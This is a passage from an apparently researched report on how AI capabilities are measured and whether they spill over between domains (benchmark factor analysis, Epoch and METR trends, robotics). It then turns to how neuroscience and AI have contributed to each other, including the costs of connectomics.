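The 1s are the variances of the three tests. The other term comes from the three pairs of tests, each counted twice. This combined score is the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures as much of the variance as possible. It accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of the total variance, so we lose fairly little by replacing three scores with one. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for only 33%. Factor analysis is a closely related method that sets aside the variance specific to each test. In this example, the common factor would account for 80% of the total.

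Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of dozens of publicly available language models. The first component explained about 80% of the variance, and the first three together about 97%. Within each family of models, the components rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. In 2023, a study by Burnell and colleagues had found three factors, while one by Ilić had found only one. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts these two studies and attributes their disagreement partly to the choice of tests, since a narrow set may leave out whole kinds of ability.

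Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes the best-known single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most models have taken only some of the benchmarks, so a plain average would favour those that took easy ones. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at the core of the method:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. If α were 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above it should score 88%. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. It set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models are meaningful.

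One number fits the data well, though not perfectly. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported that the first component explained about half the variance in the scores behind the index. This is well below Ruan and colleagues' 80%, probably in part because Epoch used newer and more varied benchmarks and had to estimate many missing scores. Every benchmark had a positive weight in this component, so models above average on one tended to be above average on the rest. The second component was only borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

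In a separate analysis, Epoch AI ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch's summary gives 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, but its methods note reverses the two figures. If the summary is right, a model's ranking on a mathematics test predicts its ranking in programming nearly as well as its ranking on another mathematics test.

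### Why a common factor does not prove spillover

In the example with three tests, suppose that 80% of the variance in each test's scores comes from how much computing power the developers used, and 20% from work they did for that test alone. Suppose also that nothing a model learns for one test helps it with another. The correlations would still be 0.8, and the first component would still account for 87% of the variance. If we compared only models trained with the same computing power, the correlations would fall to zero and the first component would account for 33%.

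Real benchmark data have this problem, because newer models generally use more computing power and do better at almost everything. Epoch AI gives the example of tests by METR, a research non-profit, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart would rank in the same order on nearly any benchmark. A reading test called Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. The same problem arises when comparing two trends that both rise over time, except that here the data points are models instead of years.

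Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, spillovers are strong because one underlying ability governs all the tasks, so whatever raises a model's score in mathematics raises its other scores too. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want models that can do everything. Scores rise together because there is money to pay for all the separate work, and broad progress would slow if the money ran short.

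Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming, but its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in most generations of Claude. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores. Skill at programming may have begun to help with mathematics, or Anthropic may have put more work into mathematics, and the scores can't show which.

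An experiment can separate these explanations by changing only what a model learns from. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) trained some language models on text alone and others on a mixture of text and code. Compared with text alone, the mixture improved performance on reasoning tasks in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and programming performance about twelvefold. Training on code therefore helped reasoning, but far less than it helped programming. The experiment covered fairly small models and only the first stage of their training, so the effect on reasoning could be larger or smaller in today's systems.

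Epoch AI estimates that progress on its index became 90% faster in April 2024, and that progress on METR's measure became 40% faster that October. Both changes came around the time developers began building reasoning models, which they train by trial and reward to work through a problem before answering. The new training method may have caused both. But the two measures cover many of the same models, so the changes largely reflect the same speedup rather than separate ones in two subfields.

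### Uneven progress

Epoch publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics and programming, but scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the index can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than programming. METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, is more useful here. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

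METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from existing benchmarks in several domains. For software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons ranged from about 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If they doubled every four months, they would reach the other domains' current levels in about two years. Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured with a different method, took about 20 months to double. At that rate, it would improve about 2.3-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold for a domain that doubles every four months.

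METR calls the individual estimates noisy, partly because it often had to guess how long a task would take a person. It also found no domain in which progress had clearly stalled, as one would expect if a common cause helped all of them, but some more than others. On its current page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still describes AI capabilities as "jagged" and expects horizons to vary greatly between domains.

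Computer use was two years behind in 2025 but has improved a great deal since then. METR drew on OSWorld, a benchmark whose developers had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 89.3% on a later version, OSWorld 2.1. The figure is Anthropic's own and doesn't convert directly into a time horizon, but it suggests that models no longer fail at most computer-use tasks.

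The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, a domain much closer to programming. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a stricter horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculated for software from METR's data. The rates could be similar because of a spillover, since finding a weakness in a program requires understanding code. They could equally be similar because both organisations test many of the same models.

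Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better at cyber tasks than either trend implied. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's software data, the doubling time shortened only from 4.2 to 4 months, so cyber skills may have jumped more than software skills in general. However, AISI's test is close to the limit of what it can measure. It has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a low cap on how much text it could process. AISI says it is too early to tell whether the jump is the start of a faster trend.

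Robotics performance remains uneven even within a single model. For Gemini Robotics 2, which DeepMind released in July 2026, gmagazine lists a success rate of 89.6% for precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper. With five-fingered hands, its success rate was 40% on a task with a ziplock bag and 36% at screwing in a light bulb. Parada (2026) wrote in the model's announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, that transferring skills from one robot body to another was still very difficult. If skills don't transfer easily between two robots, there is little reason to expect them to transfer automatically from language to robotics.

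The version released in November did better in real factories. At two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays in the order that each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96% of the time in what DeepMind describes as a pilot test. It therefore failed once in every 25 attempts, which matters on a production line. UA.News reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining gap to be difficult to close. Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in one job and the ability to do many.

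None of the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch's first component involves a physical robot. A forecaster who expects robots to improve as fast as the index must therefore assume a link between language models and robotics that the index doesn't measure. The RT-2 experiment suggests the link exists, but it can't show how much robots will gain from each new language model.

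## What neuroscience has given to AI

Nearly all programs for vision, translation, robotics and conversation now run on artificial neural networks, which began as an attempt to describe the brain. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt added a way to learn by changing the strengths of the connections after each mistake. Language models still store what they learn in these connection strengths, called weights.

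The original model was poor biology. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that it was "complete rubbish", because real nervous systems are wired quite differently. Engineers still found it useful, so an idea from neuroscience can help AI even if it is inaccurate.

Whether neuroscience sped AI up depends partly on whether engineers would soon have found the same ideas without it. This can't be tested directly, but it helps to check which discovery came first and whether anyone reached the same idea another way. Gershman (2024) examined some of the best-known examples in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* and concluded that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) gives neuroscience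 much more credit for the same history.

### Convolutional networks

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Each of the cells they called "simple" responded to light in one small region of the cat's view, the cell's receptive field. Light in one part of the field excited the cell and light in another part suppressed it, so many cells responded best to a line or edge at a particular angle. They later described "complex" cells, which respond to such a line anywhere within a region, and suggested that each one combines the signals of several simple cells.

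Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980 is an artificial network that alternates layers of simple and complex units, modelled on the simple and complex cells of the visual cortex. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits. They used backpropagation, a method that works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it.

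A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across a picture and records how well each patch matches it. Suppose the picture has 28 × 28 pixels and the next layer has one unit for each pixel. Connecting every unit to every pixel would take 784 × 784 weights, or about 615,000. Connecting each unit only to its own patch of 5 × 5 pixels would take about 19,600, and if all the units also shared the same weights, the network would need only 25. Real networks use many filters, but the reduction is the same for each one, and a network with fewer weights can learn from fewer examples.

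The small patches in a convolutional network resemble receptive fields, but its shared weights contradict what Hubel and Wiesel found. Weight sharing treats cells in different places as identical. Gershman points out that the real cells had receptive fields of different shapes, with widths from 4 to 10 degrees of the cat's visual field. The cells also differed in their response to each eye. Of 45 cells, 36 responded to only one eye and 9 to either.

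Engineers had a separate reason to share weights, since a 7 is still a 7 wherever it appears on the page. In the late 1980s Alex Waibel and colleagues applied the same weights at every point in speech recordings, because a sound can come early or late. Researchers would therefore probably have developed convolutional networks without the cat experiments. It might have taken some years longer, since Fukushima's layers gave later researchers a design to start from. Hassabis and colleagues also credit the cat experiments with max pooling, in which a network keeps only the strongest response in each patch.

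The structure of convolutional networks, which was inspired by the visual cortex, is probably the clearest example of what AI has taken from neuroscience, but it matters less now that data are plentiful. Vision transformers have much less of this structure built in, yet they matched or beat convolutional networks when trained on enough photographs.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, which often arrive long after the actions that earned them. A chess program may make its winning move twenty moves before the game ends. Temporal-difference (TD) learning lets it learn before then, by comparing each prediction with the next one:

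δ = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

V(now) is the program's estimate of the total reward it will receive from its present situation onwards, V(next) is its estimate one step later, and r is any reward it receives in between. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The error δ is positive if things are going better than estimated. The program adds a fraction α of this error to V(now).

Suppose an animal has learned that a light means juice worth 1, so V(light) = 1. An experimenter then plays a tone before the light and gives no juice. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the error when the light comes on is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so V(tone) rises from 0 to 0.5 even though juice has never followed the tone. Real animals also learn this way, which psychologists call second-order conditioning. An influential theory from 1972 could not explain it because it assumed animals learn only from rewards themselves.

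Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed TD learning, knew these experiments well. Hassabis and colleagues conclude that research on animals and the development of the algorithm were inseparable. Gershman compares Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on conditioning with a chapter they published in 1990. Both draw on largely the same animal data, but only the chapter uses TD learning, which they had worked out in between by clarifying the engineering problem. If the data had pointed strongly to the algorithm, Gershman argues, they would have found it by 1981. Gershman may expect too much of the data, since people can take years to see what an experiment implies. Sutton and Barto's interest in animals may also have kept them working on the problem.

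In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that learned by moving its evaluation of each position towards its evaluation of positions later in the game. AI would very likely have arrived at some form of temporal-difference (TD) learning from this work, even without research on animals.

The brain itself came into the story later. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the TD error with recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, cells that release the chemical dopamine:

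| Event | TD error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Fire in a burst |
| A light comes on that the monkey has learned to associate with juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Fire in a burst |
| Juice follows the light as expected | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Barely change |
| No juice follows the light | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Fire less than usual |

The match is good evidence that the brain does something like TD learning, but here an algorithm from AI explained the brain. Hassabis and colleagues call the exchange a "virtuous circle". To complete the circle, the dopamine result would have had to improve AI in turn. It may have done so by persuading AI researchers that reinforcement learning was worth pursuing, though this effect would be hard to trace.

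### Experience replay

In 2015 DeepMind published a network called DQN that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Consecutive moments in a game look almost the same, and a network that learns from them in order can overwrite what it learned earlier. DQN therefore stored its experiences and learned from random samples of them, a method called experience replay. This also let DQN learn from the same experience many times.

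Many neuroscientists think that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records new events quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly. During sleep and rest, patterns of activity from earlier events recur in both, which may be how the neocortex learns from the hippocampus without losing older knowledge. Hassabis and colleagues, all of whom worked at DeepMind, write that this theory "directly inspired" experience replay, a method in which an AI system stores past experiences and trains on them again.

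The dates make it less clear that experience replay came from neuroscience. Long-Ji Lin described it, under that name, in 1992, because he wanted robots to learn more from each trial. The earliest paper that Hassabis and colleagues cite for the theory came out in 1995. Neuroscientists had suggested since the early 1970s that the hippocampus might teach the neocortex, so Lin could have known of the idea, but his engineering goal was reason enough to use replay. AI also influenced the 1995 theory. Hassabis and colleagues explain that its proponents were trying to solve catastrophic forgetting, a problem revealed by artificial networks, in which learning a new task wipes out an old one.

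Neuroscience deserves more credit for a related method called episodic control, because the theory of the brain clearly came first. In 2007 Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan argued that an animal with little experience of its surroundings does best by repeating whatever worked in the most similar situation it remembers. In 2016 Charles Blundell and colleagues built a program that chose its moves this way. It learned Atari games much faster than other deep networks, particularly early in training, which supported the theory.

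### Attention

The eye and brain concentrate on one place or object at a time instead of processing a whole scene equally. In 2014, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues drew on research on visual attention to build a network that worked in much the same way. It took a detailed "glimpse" of one part of a picture, then chose where to look next.

The attention mechanism in today's language models came from work on machine translation. Early neural translation programs encoded each sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues built a program that could use every word of the original as it chose each word of the translation. The transformer extended this method in 2017. Hassabis and colleagues include Bahdanau's program among those inspired by research on attention, but *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through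 NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) describes attention-based networks as only "loosely inspired" by the brain.

The calculation itself doesn't look much like the brain's. For every word, a transformer computes a list of numbers called a query and another called a key. To score how relevant "river" is to "bank", it multiplies the query for "bank" by the key for "river", number by number, and adds up the results. Suppose this score is 2 in "the bank of the river", and "bank" scores 0 with itself and the other three words. The transformer raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so "river" gets a weight of e² / (e² + 4), or 0.65, and the other four words get about 0.09 each. It then mixes information from the five words in those proportions.

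The shared name makes the link between attention in AI and attention in the brain look stronger than it is. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* sets out two differences. A transformer scores every pair of words, whereas a person attends selectively, according to what they expect or intend. A transformer also multiplies queries by keys, both of which change with the sentence, whereas most operations in a neural network multiply a signal by a fixed weight. Multiplying two signals like this would be awkward for neurons. AI researchers would probably have found Bahdanau's method without any research on visual attention, because it solved a clear engineering problem.

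### The case that neuroscience still has much to give

Hassabis and colleagues argue that a design for general AI is hard to find by trial and error, because there are a vast number of possible designs and perhaps very few of them work. They look to the human brain because it is the only proof that a working design exists, and they want to borrow its algorithms without copying its cells and chemistry. They also think neuroscience can validate existing methods. If an algorithm works poorly in a machine but turns out to be central to the brain, engineers have a reason to keep trying to improve it.

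One of their examples concerns learning several tasks in turn. When mice learn a task, some of the tiny bumps on their neurons that receive signals grow larger and stay larger for months, even while the mice learn other things. If experimenters reverse the growth, the mice forget the task. A DeepMind method called elastic weight consolidation gives an artificial network similar protection. While the network learns a new task, it minimises

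error on the new task + (λ/2) × the sum over all weights i of F_i·(w_i − w_i*)²

Here w_i* is the value of a weight after the old task, F_i is how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the protection. The formula therefore penalizes changes to important weights more heavily, as if stiffer springs held them in place. It can also be derived approximately from probability theory by treating what the network learned from the old task as prior knowledge, so an engineer could again have reached it without the research on mice.

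Zador, LeCun and 25 other researchers call neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in AI and want more investment in NeuroAI, the field that combines the two. They argue that the hardest part of intelligence is what animals evolved over 500 million years, such as moving, handling objects and coping with surprises. They see language and abstract thought as a fairly small addition. They therefore propose an "embodied Turing test". An artificial beaver would pass if nobody could tell its behaviour, including its dam-building, from a real beaver's.

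Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it would need about 5,700 years to use as much energy. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because many people can use a model once it is trained, and because the brain's figure leaves out the evolution that produced it. But the brain does show that a much more energy-efficient design is possible.

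Progress since 2023 has not followed the order that Zador and colleagues recommended. AI systems have become very good at programming and mathematics without first matching the physical skills of animals such as beavers. Google DeepMind's robots have improved largely by building on models of language and images, with little direct help from research on animal movement. Still, Zador and colleagues were right that physical skill is difficult. Gemini Robotics 2 usually failed to screw in a light bulb with five-fingered hands. Whether neuroscience is the way to achieve such skill remains an open question.

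### The case that scale and engineering matter more

About ten years ago, recurrent networks seemed the best choice for speech and language. Their units feed signals back to one another, as the brain's neurons do, which gives them a memory of earlier input. The Transmitter describes how transformers replaced them despite being less like the brain. A transformer has no such loops and does not track time internally. It follows a conversation by processing the whole text again at each step, with the latest words added.

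Much of the later progress came from making transformers larger. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2, released a year earlier, but it had over 100 times as many parameters and could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in researchers' own ideas of how thinking works. This is a notable concession from one of the inventors of TD learning. But his argument explains why a design improves as it grows, not where the design came from.

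Gershman doubts that researchers can discover principles just by recording the brain, because they must already know what kind of pattern to look for. Neuroscientists have often taken their theories from other fields, such as information theory from communications engineering and models of memory from statistical physics. The Transmitter's essay similarly argues that ChatGPT's developers know every weight in it but still lack a deep understanding of how it works. If these arguments are right, collecting brain data faster will not speed up AI much unless theory also improves.

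Gershman doesn't rule out a contribution from neuroscience. He accepts that when two algorithms do equally well on AI tests, evidence about which one the brain uses is a helpful clue. Better recordings could also reveal things that older methods missed. But he thinks neuroscience is more useful for choosing between engineers' ideas than for supplying new ones.

Both sides mostly discuss findings, but neuroscience has also supplied AI with researchers, much as Colt's armoury supplied Hartford's bicycle makers with trained mechanics. Hassabis and colleagues note that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in the 1980s first saw what backpropagation could mean for intelligence. The method owed little to biology, and many researchers considered it implausible in a brain. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Without these people, AI researchers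 might still have found each idea, but the field might have progressed more slowly. Testing one idea at a time would miss that effect.

### What citations show

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers and their references, to trace which fields AI researchers have cited since 1950. Early AI papers had strong links to philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most strongly. In *evolution of AI*, a short summary of the work, Frank and colleagues also report a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". These fields are not the same as neuroscience, but Hassabis and colleagues include psychology in their broad definition of it. The decline also fits the account of Zador and colleagues, who support NeuroAI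 and write that exchange between the fields is far less common than it used to be, and that the findings AI does use are often decades old.

However, citations are a weak measure of neuroscience's influence on AI. If 100 of the 1,000 references in AI papers were to neuroscience in one decade, and 200 of 20,000 in a later decade, the share would fall from 10% to 1% even though the number doubled. Citations also miss older influences, because an engineer who uses a convolutional network is more likely to cite LeCun than Hubel and Wiesel.

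Two studies of AI within neuroscience use methods that could better measure neuroscience's influence on AI. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) divided neuroscience papers into those related to AI and the rest, ranked the disciplines that each group cited, and found that the two rankings grew steadily more alike. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) measured how widely the citations to each paper were spread across the topics of neuroscience, and found that since the 1990s citations to AI-related papers have generally been less widely spread than citations to other papers. Someone could do the same in reverse by checking whether AI papers that draw on neuroscience influence more of AI than similar papers that don't.

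### Brain-derived ideas in 2026

Leading language models still rely on some ideas from the study of brains and minds. They are networks of simple units that learn by adjusting weights, and they represent words as long lists of numbers, as cognitive scientists' models of sentence processing already did by 1990. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, but not always with TD learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model (2025) by having it answer each question several times and rewarding the answers that scored above the group's average. This method doesn't need the step-by-step predictions of future reward that TD learning is designed to provide.

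Researchers can isolate the value of a brain-derived idea by adding it to a system and changing nothing else. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced the first stage of some standard convolutional networks with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the area Hubel and Wiesel had studied. The model included the random noise found in that area. On a set of corrupted and deliberately misleading images, the new networks outperformed the originals by 18% and the best existing defences by 3%. Detailed neuroscience improved these networks, but existing defences had already achieved most of the gain. The networks were also tiny by today's standards, and results from vision transformers suggest that built-in structure can matter less as training data grow.

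Some groups are looking for the brain's learning algorithms directly. The best-funded newcomer may be Flourish, which the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams founded in 2025. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in April that the company was in talks with investors, and Pulse 2.0's *Flourish* later reported that it had raised $500 million. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company has its own neuroscience laboratory and hopes to cut AI models' power use more than tenfold. It says a server's graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain. That would be about 600 watts, but the ratio doesn't show how much useful work each does with its energy.

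Reardon says Flourish is developing memory systems inspired by the hippocampus and has already built models that keep learning as they are used. *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* lists talks from a US National Institutes of Health workshop in November 2024 on AI that draws on insects, neurons' branches and supporting cells called astrocytes. The Allen Institute's *developing ai models that learn like a real brain* lists a research programme on neural dynamics that aims to reveal the brain's "hidden algorithms".

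Pulse 2.0 reports that Flourish's research could take five to ten years to produce its full benefits, which would be between 2031 and 2036. If de novo AI reaches general AI before then, Flourish's main discoveries will come too late to speed its arrival, though the company's nearer-term work on memory could still help.

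## What AI gives to neuroscience, and whether the two speed each other up

Neuroscience has given AI a few broad ideas, most of them decades old. AI's help to neuroscience is easier to measure, because AI now does jobs that neuroscientists used to do by hand, and they can count the hours it saves. The best figures come from connectomics, the mapping of which neurons connect to which.

### From brain tissue to a finished map

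*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Researchers first pump chemicals through the animal's brain to fix the tissue in place. They then stain it with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes visible, and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). An electron microscope photographs every slice, and the rest of the work happens on computers.

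| Step | What happens | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing and staining | Chemicals preserve the tissue and make membranes visible | Little or nothing |
| Slicing | A diamond knife or a beam of ions removes one thin layer at a time | Little or nothing |
| Imaging | Electron microscopes photograph each layer | Compresses the images |
| Alignment | Software lines up neighbouring images and repairs flaws | Much of the work |
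| Segmentation | Software works out which parts of the images belong to the same neuron | Nearly all of the work |
| Proofreading | People find and correct the software's mistakes | A growing share |
| Labelling | Researchers mark the synapses and the types of neuron | Finds most of the synapses |

A recent product of this process is the map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which has about 166,000 neurons. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as joint work by Google, the Janelia Research Campus and other partners. The researchers had to cut the tissue into blocks, which left small gaps in the reassembled images. Michał Januszewski of Google explains in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that a generative model, which produces new images,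 filled in the gaps and removed the seams. A second model then traced each neuron through the whole volume. The filled-in tissue is a guess, but the second model makes fewer mistakes when it doesn't have to cross a visible seam.

*ConnectomeBench* (2025) describes two kinds of mistakes the software makes: split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join parts of different neurons. Even rare mistakes matter because neurons are so long compared with the thickness of the slices. An axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, crosses 50,000 images if it is 1 mm long and the slices are 20 nanometres thick. If the software made one mistake in every 10,000 images on average, it would make about five along this axon, and the chance of tracing it perfectly would be less than 1%. With one mistake in every 100,000 images, the chance would be about 61%.

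### How much human work AI saves

Before automation, tracing one neuron in a fruit fly's brain took a person about 11 hours, according to figures that Zanichelli and colleagues collected. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), puts the proofreading time for a fly neuron at 20 to 30 minutes. These figures suggest that software has removed about 96% of the human work, but the comparison is rough because they come from different projects and may not cover the same amount of checking.

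An older estimate also suggests that tracing neurons now takes far less labour. HHMI, the US medical institute that runs Janelia, reports that the biologist Gerry Rubin once expected tracing every neuron in a fly by hand to take 250 people two decades, or 5,000 person-years. HHMI says that customised microscopes, a team of proofreaders and a partnership with Google sped up the work by "orders of magnitude".

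Mouse neurons are larger and branch more. Proofreading a pyramidal neuron in the cortex, one of the hardest kinds, takes about 40 hours, even if the proofreader follows only the local part of its axon. The best-known mouse map covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, and proofreaders had fully corrected only about 1,700 of its roughly 100,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (*Nature*, 2025) describes automatic segmentation as exceptionally accurate but still finds proofreading necessary for large maps.

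Researchers are therefore also using AI to correct the errors. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a program on past human corrections and tested it on the male fly. They estimate that it could deliver 90% of the value of one kind of proofreading at 80% lower cost. In a second test, it automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, work that would have taken a person four years. This saving is useful but tiny compared with Rubin's 5,000 person-years, most of which earlier segmentation software had already made unnecessary.

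PATHFINDER, a Google system from 2025, could bring a much larger gain in the mouse. It generates many ways to assemble fragments into neurons, and a second network rejects those that don't look like real neurons. Its developers reported that proofreaders could cover up to 84 times as much mouse tissue in the same time. Schons gives a rate of 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If this refers to hours of proofreader time, a whole mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would still take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years.

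The figure of 84 comes from a single preprint, in which the developers used unusually good images from a new type of microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues think the figure would transform the economics of brain mapping if it holds for other data. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* reports that training on artificial neurons has since made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate, but that people still need years to verify a map of a fly's brain.

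### What a mapped neuron costs

The first connectome, published in 1986, was of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or about $5 million in total, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. This 165-fold fall over 38 years averages about 13% a year, a little faster than the 10% for solar panels in Farmer and Lafond's data but much slower than the 40% for transistors. The rate is only approximate because the two costs are expert estimates for different animals.

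These sources don't show how much of the fall came from AI and how much from faster microscopes. One way to compare them is by how much each could save on the same project. According to Schons, a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging for a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million and proofreading would cost $7–21 billion. The table uses the midpoints of these ranges and ignores other costs.

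| Change from the 2023 estimate | Imaging | Proofreading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.25 billion | $14 billion | $14.25 billion |
| Imaging 10 times cheaper | $0.025 billion | $14 billion | $14.03 billion |
| Proofreading 84 times cheaper | $0.25 billion | $0.17 billion | $0.42 billion |
| Both | $0.025 billion | $0.17 billion | $0.19 billion |

At 2023 costs, cheaper imaging would save less than 2%, while PATHFINDER's full gain in proofreading would save 97%. But once proofreading was that cheap, the same improvement in imaging would cut the remaining cost by more than half. The share of the saving we credit to AI therefore depends partly on which improvement we count first.

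Better images also make the software more accurate, so it is even harder to separate AI's contribution from that of imaging. For instance, Zanichelli and colleagues report a fivefold gain in proofreading efficiency on a set of mouse images and attribute it to both better imaging and better reconstruction. A fivefold gain would reduce the total in the table to about $3 billion.

Most of the cost was labour, so the hours AI saved on fly neurons suggest that it contributed more than microscopes did to the historical fall from $16,500 to $100. But the software also needed faster microscopes, because it traced neurons in millions of digital images, whereas the worm's mappers had traced them by hand on photographic prints.

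At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human brain with 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. These totals are probably too low at present, because $100 is the price for small animals. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, which would come to $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. This is several times the Wellcome estimate, probably in part because services charge more than the proofreaders' wages and because some neurons are much harder to proofread.

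Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain for about $1 billion would require the full cost per neuron to fall to about $10 for a mouse and $0.01 for a human. Falling from $100 to $0.01 would take nearly 70 years if the cost dropped 13% a year, or 18 years at the 40% a year that transistors achieved. PATHFINDER suggests that costs could fall much faster than 13% a year for a while, but only until imaging and other physical work make up most of the total.

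Other inventions could make proofreading cheaper without better AI. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is developing protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own combination of colours, so that software can match two pieces of a neuron even if the tissue between them is missing. The method works with expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue with a gel until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Schons thinks that these two methods and PATHFINDER together offer a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Of the three, only PATHFINDER is an advance in AI. Researchers have not yet shown that barcodes work across a whole mammalian brain, partly because the viruses that carry them into neurons don't reach every cell.

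### Predicting neural activity and experimental results

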